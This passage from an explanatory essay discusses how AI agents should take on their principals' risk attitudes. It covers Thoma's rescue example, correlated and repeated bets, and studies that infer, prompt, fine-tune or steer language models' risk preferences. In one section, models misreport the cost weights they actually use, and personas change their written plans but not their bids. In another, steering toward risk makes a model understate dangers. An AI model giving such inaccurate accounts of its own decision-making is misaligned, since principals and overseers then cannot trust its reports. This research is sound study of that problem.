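| What makes it predictable | Users know themselves, and the fit is good | The developer publishes its track record |

Whether people need a proxy or a tool depends partly on whether they care about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly stakes their retirement savings on an extremely risky bet. The bet pays off and leaves the client slightly richer than a safer investment would have. If the client cares only about money, they have lost nothing, and they need only a tool that gets good results. If they also mind having their savings put at risk, the adviser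 has harmed them despite the profit, and they need a proxy.

Giving people control can conflict with benefiting them. Someone who prefers the safer option for every investment will probably retire with much less than they could have had. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce the broker Charles Schwab's comparison of how $10,000 would have grown in different model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative portfolio reaches $389,519 with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and the aggressive one reaches $892,028 with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An ordinary saver can understand this choice, and the options exclude extremes such as a portfolio entirely in stocks.

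A travel assistant could come with similar figures, such as the share of flights its users miss and their average wait at the airport. Such figures make tools more predictable in practice than a proxy fitted to one person. The proxy has no comparable track record, and its predictability depends on that person knowing how they would choose.

Developers also share the blame for what an agent does to other people if they build it to copy a reckless user's attitude to risk. A self-driving car, for example, should not learn from its owner to drive 30 miles per hour over the limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore want developers to restrict the range of risk attitudes an agent can adopt, even when it acts as a user's proxy.

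Developers can also design a system so that the blame falls on someone with little real control. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although the car had sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. An agent that asks for approval too late for its user to read the plan could shift blame to the user in the same way.

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards off-the-shelf tools, partly because one person's risk attitude is hard to measure accurately. OpenAI funded the work, and the paper's conclusion gives developers more say, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it. The argument seems most convincing for routine investing and travel, where most users mainly want good results, and weaker for choosing between medical treatments, where the patient may care a great deal about which risks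 they run.

A tool also needs a default risk attitude for users it knows nothing about. Clatterbuck and colleagues report Buchak's view that someone deciding for a stranger should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason. In her example, a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off without repairing them, but not to repair them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a cautious default also harms people, since a client whose planner is too cautious loses a chance of higher returns.

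In the wealth example, taking the sure $45,000 for a person with log utility and $1 million costs them about $3,800, because the gamble was worth about $48,800 to them. Taking the gamble for the person with $100,000 costs about $3,600. The two losses are almost equal in dollars, but the poorer person loses nearly ten times as large a share of their wealth. That is a reason for agents to be cautious by default with large sums, and it doesn't depend on any special principle about harm.

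### One rescue or a hundred

Clatterbuck and colleagues mostly consider one user at a time, but an agent's designer decides how thousands of copies will choose, and that can change which risk attitude looks sensible. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, explores this with the example of a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody.

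All the lives count equally, so the expected number saved is 1 at the first accident and 1.5 at the second. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would still choose to save one person for certain, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. They are averse to risk itself, since a curved utility function can't explain their caution when the third life saved is worth as much as the first.

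If a designer has to settle 100 such independent choices at once, always taking the safe option saves exactly 100 people. Always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. From the designer's position, insisting on the safe option looks unreasonable.

The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the advantage. In another version of Thoma's example, the riskier rescue has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so it saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 cases, it would do worse than the safe option about 46% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 independent cases. A rescue service might never see that many, although a company that sells self-driving cars might.

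Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual user must sometimes be risk-averse, while an agent acting for its designers or for regulators should be risk-neutral. Self-driving cars that share their owners' caution would almost certainly kill more people in total than risk-neutral ones. But risk-neutral cars would make choices that some owners find reckless, on matters where reasonable people disagree, and the owners would have to bear the consequences.

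Thoma argues that anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has a claim to have it judged from their own position. An agent can't satisfy both the user's claim and the developer's when their positions call for different choices. This poses a problem for Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposal that users and developers simply share responsibility. A developer who imposes risk neutrality should therefore accept more of the blame when a gamble fails.

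Thoma's argument for neutrality is about whatever is valuable, such as lives, and it does not automatically apply to money. Suppose a million people each have $100,000 and log utility, and their agents all take the gamble from the start of this section. Together they gain about $50 billion instead of a certain $45 billion, but about half of them get nothing, and the winners do not compensate them. The gamble was a worse prospect for each person than the sure sum, and it almost certainly produces less total utility than the sure sum would. Here, even a designer who cares only about the overall result should choose the sure sum for everyone.

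### When bets average out

Repetition helps much more when the gains and losses all go to the same person. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The expected gain is $125 per toss, or $12,500 in total, and the chance of losing money over a hundred tosses is only about 7%.

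Risk-weighted expected utility gives the same pattern. With r(p) = p² and equal value for every dollar, a single toss is worth −750 + 0.25 × 1,750 = −$312.50, while the package of a hundred tosses is worth about +$7,600. An agent that evaluated each toss separately would refuse all of them, and its principal would miss out on a package they wanted.

An agent has good reason to be nearly risk-neutral in its routine work. An agent that places hundreds of small orders or handles hundreds of minor support requests makes far more choices than a person usually would, and most of them risk little. A little caution in each would add up to a large and nearly certain loss. This argument depends on three conditions, though, and an agent can violate each of them without any single decision looking wrong.

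**The bets must be independent.** If one coin decided all hundred tosses, the principal would have an even chance of losing $75,000. Partial correlation also does a lot of damage. When n bets each have a standard deviation of σ and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

One toss has a standard deviation of $875. The average of a hundred independent tosses has a standard deviation of $87.50. If the correlation between any two tosses is 0.2, that figure is about $399, more than three times the expected gain per toss, and adding more tosses cannot bring it below $391.

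Copies of the same model are likely to make correlated choices, since they tend to process the same evidence in the same way. They may also make the same mistakes. If the rescue centre's software estimates a 50% chance of success for every risky rescue and the true figure is 30%, a hundred such rescues will save 90 people on average, fewer than the safe option would. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as a warning about automated systems that are fast, numerous and correlated.

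**The principal must have enough left to continue after any run of losses.** Suppose an agent repeatedly invests a person's entire $100,000 in a venture that gains 60% or loses 50% with equal probability. Each round has an expected return of 5%. After 20 rounds, average wealth is about $265,000 because a few people win enormous amounts, but the median person has only about $10,700, and three-quarters have lost money. Someone with log utility would stake only a sixth of their wealth in each round, whereas an agent with an expected-value scaffold would stake all of it.

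Relying on expected-value estimates is risky when an action could cause irreversible harm. If an action has a 0.1% chance of destroying the only copy of a principal's records, doing it a thousand times gives a 63% chance of losing them, and later successes do not bring them back. An expected-value calculation can account for this in principle, provided that the payoff for a failure includes everything the principal could no longer do without the records. In practice, an agent that assesses one deletion at a time can easily underestimate that loss. A separate check before irreversible actions, such as asking the principal, guards against this mistake without requiring an accurate estimate.

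### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Developers' guidance for their models addresses this kind of harm more directly than it addresses gambles with money. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers cases where a model understands a task but does it badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Its remedies include "controlling side effects", "expressing uncertainty" and "staying within bounds". OpenAI tells the model to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate" when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants.

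In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described agents as filling in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its models to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". On the document's web page, Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and says it directly shapes the models' training. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, so a principal can't treat the text as a measurement of how a given model handles risk.

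These instructions give an agent good reason to check before it deletes a database, but they don't specify how much expected value it should give up for a safer result. An agent that follows all of them could still choose either the sure $45,000 or the gamble. To choose well, it would need to know how much money its principal has and how the principal feels about losing the chance of more.

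## Giving a model its principal's risk attitude

A principal can tell an agent how they feel about losses and missed chances, but the agent may not act accordingly. To check, the principal has to measure the attitude behind the agent's choices and compare it with the one they asked for. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this using only the model's replies.

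### Inferring costs from choices

The study used the same four models and hypothetical one-shot diagnoses as the group's earlier test of stated probabilities. The researchers searched for the three costs that best explained each model's choices, given the probabilities it had stated:

| Action | Expected cost if the stated probability of illness is p |
|---|---|
| Diagnose | (1 − p) × cost of a false positive |
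| Rule out | p × cost of a false negative |
| Defer | cost of deferring |

Their choice rule gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−expected cost). A model can therefore fail to pick the action with the lowest expected cost, and it makes this mistake most often when two actions have nearly the same expected cost.

Suppose a model rules out illness when its probability is below 10%, diagnoses it above 60%, and defers in between. At 60%, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss. Diagnosing then has a 40% chance of being a false positive, so the loss from deferring is 0.4 times the loss from a false positive. At 10%, ruling out and deferring have the same expected loss, so the loss from a false negative is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times the loss from a false positive. Choices can reveal only ratios like these, not the absolute size of each loss.

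The ratios are reliable only if the model's stated probabilities match its real estimates. When there are two actions to choose from, a model that acts above a stated 10% seems to treat a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model halves its real estimates when it writes them down, its real threshold is 20% and the ratio is 4. Yamin and colleagues found that averaging five stated probabilities changed the inferred ratios by less than 2%, so random noise is probably not a problem, but this doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

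### What the models said they valued

The researchers also asked each model which costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the lowest-cost action under different sets of costs.

| | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
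| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than chance at describing its own costs, since picking among three actions at random would give about 33%. All four models tended to exaggerate how heavily they weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help.

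The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. Models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, and any low enough cost of deferring would match that. Even so, a principal who asks a model how it weighs two errors should not trust the answer much.

In the last column, adding a model's own probability to the prompt made its choices more consistent, but it also made the model defer less, as if deferring carried a larger penalty. An expected-value scaffold that makes a model consider a probability before choosing may therefore also change its risk attitude.

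Supplying the true probability had a similar side effect on the models' costs. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model would gain from better probabilities if its costs stayed the same, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). When they let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. Anyone who corrects a model's probabilities should then measure its risk attitude again.

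### Telling the model what errors cost

Yamin and colleagues next wrote the desired costs into the prompt and inferred the model's costs again. They measured progress towards the target on a logarithmic scale, so a model that moved from a ratio of 16 to 4 was halfway to a target of 1. They counted a model as on target if it moved between 80% and 120% of the full distance.

The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and did so most often for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot it.

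Newer models did better in a simpler task. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each at three reasoning levels, on hypothetical one-shot emergency cases in which the model had to decide whether to send a patient to an emergency department. Seven versions of the prompt described in plain language how serious a missed emergency was compared with a needless referral, from 100 times as serious to one hundredth as serious.

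GPT-5.4 followed these ratios closely across most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 mini and the two DeepSeek V4 models did so only with reasoning and barely responded to the ratios without it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes.

When the prompt gave no ratio, the inferred ratio varied widely between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that lowered the reasoning level to save money could change its triage policy without noticing.

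The researchers used this approach to reexamine an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies while referring about 10% of other cases. They attribute much of the problem to unstated priorities rather than poor medical judgement. GPT-5 mini, the model reportedly behind the service, was good at ranking patients by risk. When the prompt stated that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as serious as a needless referral, the model caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no increase in needless referrals.

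The lack of additional false alarms fits this explanation poorly. A lower threshold normally increases both false alarms and detected emergencies, so an improvement in detection alone suggests that the default choices were also inconsistent with the model's own estimates. Yamin and colleagues accept that a different threshold does not explain the whole gap. The evidence is also more limited than the number of cases suggests. Each patient description came in 16 versions, which varied details such as race and sex, so the 64 emergencies in the main analysis would come from only four descriptions.

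A hospital can also put its priorities in code instead of the prompt. If a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as a needless referral, the code should refer patients when a well-calibrated model puts the probability of an emergency above 1/6, or about 17%. Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues chose each model's threshold using cases that physicians had already reviewed. If only one in six patients to whom a model assigns a 40% probability turns out to have an emergency, the threshold for that model should be 40%. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relationship between its probabilities and real outcomes stays the same.

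### Describing the person

Most people don't think of their preferences as cost ratios, and would find it easier to describe themselves and let the model work out their attitude to risk. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested this with 400 invented people and two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In three hypothetical, one-shot tasks, the models labelled each person's risk attitude, divided $10 between a share index fund and government bonds on the person's behalf, and chose between gambles and sure amounts as that person.

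Llama labelled 94.5% of the women risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. It put an average of $5.11 into shares for women and $6.33 for men. The difference almost disappeared in the gambles, where the fitted value exponent was 1.22 for both groups and the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men.

Liu and colleagues count the first two tasks as successes because human studies find that women are more risk-averse on average. But this average difference does not mean that nearly every woman is risk-averse, and an agent that assumed so would be too cautious for many of them. Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, also found that models' scores for investors' risk appetite varied with attributes such as country and gender.

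To improve the match, Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two replies. For each person, they paired a statement that fitted the person's risk attitude with one that did not. The attitude labels came from the model's own answers in the first task, so the training could reinforce the model's stereotypes.

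They then tested the models on new descriptions that made people's risk attitudes clearer. For people averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55. For people who sought risk in both, it fell from 0.42 to 0.16. Both changes were in the right direction, but a λ of 0.55 still gives a loss only about half the weight of an equal gain, which is far too bold for a risk-averse person. The value exponent for gains hardly changed. The conference version of the paper (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that DPO helped with the loss-related parameters.

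A persona can also state the risk attitude directly. In their foraging study, Okada and colleagues wrote eight such personas, measured how boldly Llama 3.3 70B acted with each, and kept three for the main experiment. These three scored 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40 on a fitted scale where higher numbers mean bolder choices, and people averaged 0.74. A developer could likewise test a series of personas and choose the one that brings the agent's behaviour closest to the principal's.

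The match may not last when the agent works with others, because paired agents moved towards each other's choices. The developer would therefore need to test the persona again in the team where the agent will work.

### Personas in auctions

Risk attitude should make no difference in some decisions, such as how much to bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at $30 should bid $30, however cautious they are. If the highest rival bid is $27, bidding $25 gives up a $3 gain. If the highest rival bid is $33, bidding $35 wins the item at a $3 loss. Bidding below $30 gives no extra protection against a loss, because someone who bids $30 never pays more than that.

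In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran simulated auctions of this kind with four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote a short plan before it bid.

| Added to the prompt | Average distance between bid and value | What happened to the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.20 | |
| Risk-averse persona | $4.71 | Mentions of risk rose from 29% to 99% of plans |
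| Risk-seeking persona | $3.49 | Aggressive language rose from 6% to 66% of plans |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $1.95 | No plan repeated the point |
| A description of what happens if you win or lose | $1.29 | Mentions of the payment rule stayed at 33% |

The risk-averse persona made the bids worse, although this result was not significant in a stricter test treating each model as a single observation. The risk-seeking persona changed what the models wrote but had no clear effect on what they bid, so an agent can express its principal's risk attitude without acting on it.

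Explaining the payoffs worked better than either persona. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in a second task, in which models ranked schools under rules that always reward honest rankings. Adding an explanation that a rejection only redirects an application cut the average ranking error from 4.2% to 0.2%. A scaffold could therefore first remove any option that is worse than another whatever happens, then apply the principal's risk attitude to the remaining options.

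### Examples, fine-tuning and activation steering

Instead of a vague description such as "fairly cautious", a principal could give the model a calibrated example, such as "I would pay at most $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10." A limit of $5 would be risk-neutral, so $4 is cautious. But one example doesn't settle what the principal would pay at other stakes. For a toss worth $0 or $10,000, the same principal would pay up to $4,000 if their utility is a power curve, but only about $8.43 if it is exponential. The principal should therefore give examples at every scale the agent will deal with.

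A small model may not learn a risk attitude even from many examples. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, showed models up to 40 choices generated from a target utility function, then tested them on new hypothetical lotteries. Adding examples did not improve accuracy. Changing the tone of the prompt had a large but imprecise effect. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 with a bold one and 14.7 with a cautious one. These scores fall in the middle, highest and lowest of the scale's five categories, respectively.

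Fine-tuning came much closer to specific targets. Wang and colleagues trained six small models to match each of six utility functions. With DPO, the models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new choices. Perfect knowledge of the target would have produced 94% to 99.9% agreement, because the target's choices were partly random. These figures may overstate how precisely the models learned the attitude, since an expected-value maximiser would probably agree with many of the same choices. On a survey of everyday risks, training changed answers about finance far more than those about health, ethics or social life.

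Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Zhu and colleagues took their map of Gemma-2-9B's preferences between gambles and used regression to find a pattern of internal activity associated with the gambles it preferred. Adding this pattern made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

The strength of the steering is adjustable, but the settings do not correspond to any known level of risk aversion, so a principal would have to calibrate them on actual choices. Steering worked best in layer 39 for choices between gambles, but in layer 8 for ratings of how risky an activity was. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

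A more serious problem is that both fine-tuning and steering can change the model's estimates of danger. Wang's most risk-seeking model also gave risky activities the lowest danger ratings. When Zhu's team steered Gemma towards risk, it more often described such activities as "slightly risky" or "a minor offense". A bold principal wants an agent that accepts known dangers without underestimating them. It seems safer to get the probabilities from an unmodified model, then apply the principal's risk attitude in code.

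An enforced threshold is the best-supported option for a principal who can say how bad each kind of error would be. Putting that information in the prompt is a reasonable substitute with a capable reasoning model, as long as someone checks the result. Personas are the easiest option to write, but they give the least control over the level of risk tolerance. Fine-tuning makes sense only when one principal makes many similar decisions, because it needs a large set of example choices.

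### Learning what the principal wants

All these methods need a target risk attitude, but people's choices in risk tests shift with the wording, the format of the list and whether the money is real. Their answers also depend on the subject. In the study by Fish and colleagues, lottery choices did not predict which advice people preferred, so an agent that gives career advice should not take its risk attitude from a lottery questionnaire.

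A better approach is to ask about the decisions the agent will actually make, and to ask in more than one way. Suppose a school is setting up the adviser for students at risk of dropping out. The school first says that a missed dropout is 10 times as bad as needless support, which implies offering support when the probability of dropping out is above 1/11, or 9.1%. When the question is worded differently, the school says 5 times, which implies a threshold of 1/6, or 16.7%. The two answers lead to different actions only for students whose probability falls between those thresholds. The agent can offer support above that range, hold back below it, and ask the school about the students within it.

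The school could narrow this range by checking which of last year's students would have received support under each threshold, and which of them later dropped out. It might then settle on one number or realise that it had overlooked a downside. Its answer would be closer to a considered preference than its first reply to a questionnaire.

### A missing experiment

No study appears to have tested an expected-value scaffold against the considered choices of real principals. In both of Yamin's medical studies, the researchers set the target costs. Liu's target attitudes came from a model's labels and invented descriptions, and Wang's came from standard utility functions. In the tests of DeLLMa, the paper's own authors judged the outcomes. Fish and colleagues come closest, because their participants judged advice about their own lives, but they did not test a scaffold, and they recorded which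 of two replies people preferred rather than what they decided.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit people who often face the same kind of decision, such as clinic managers or small investors, and ask each person to decide a set of realistic cases after seeing both wordings and the likely consequences. The researchers would use half of the cases to estimate each person's costs or utilities. On the other half, they would compare the person's choices with those of a model that answers directly, a model given a written description of the person, a scaffold that maximises expected dollars, and a scaffold that uses the person's estimated utilities.

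The participants should also decide some of the cases again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. If they repeat their choices only 80% of the time, an agent that agrees with them 78% of the time is close to the practical limit. The scaffold with personal utilities would have to beat the model with a written description to justify the extra work of estimating those utilities.
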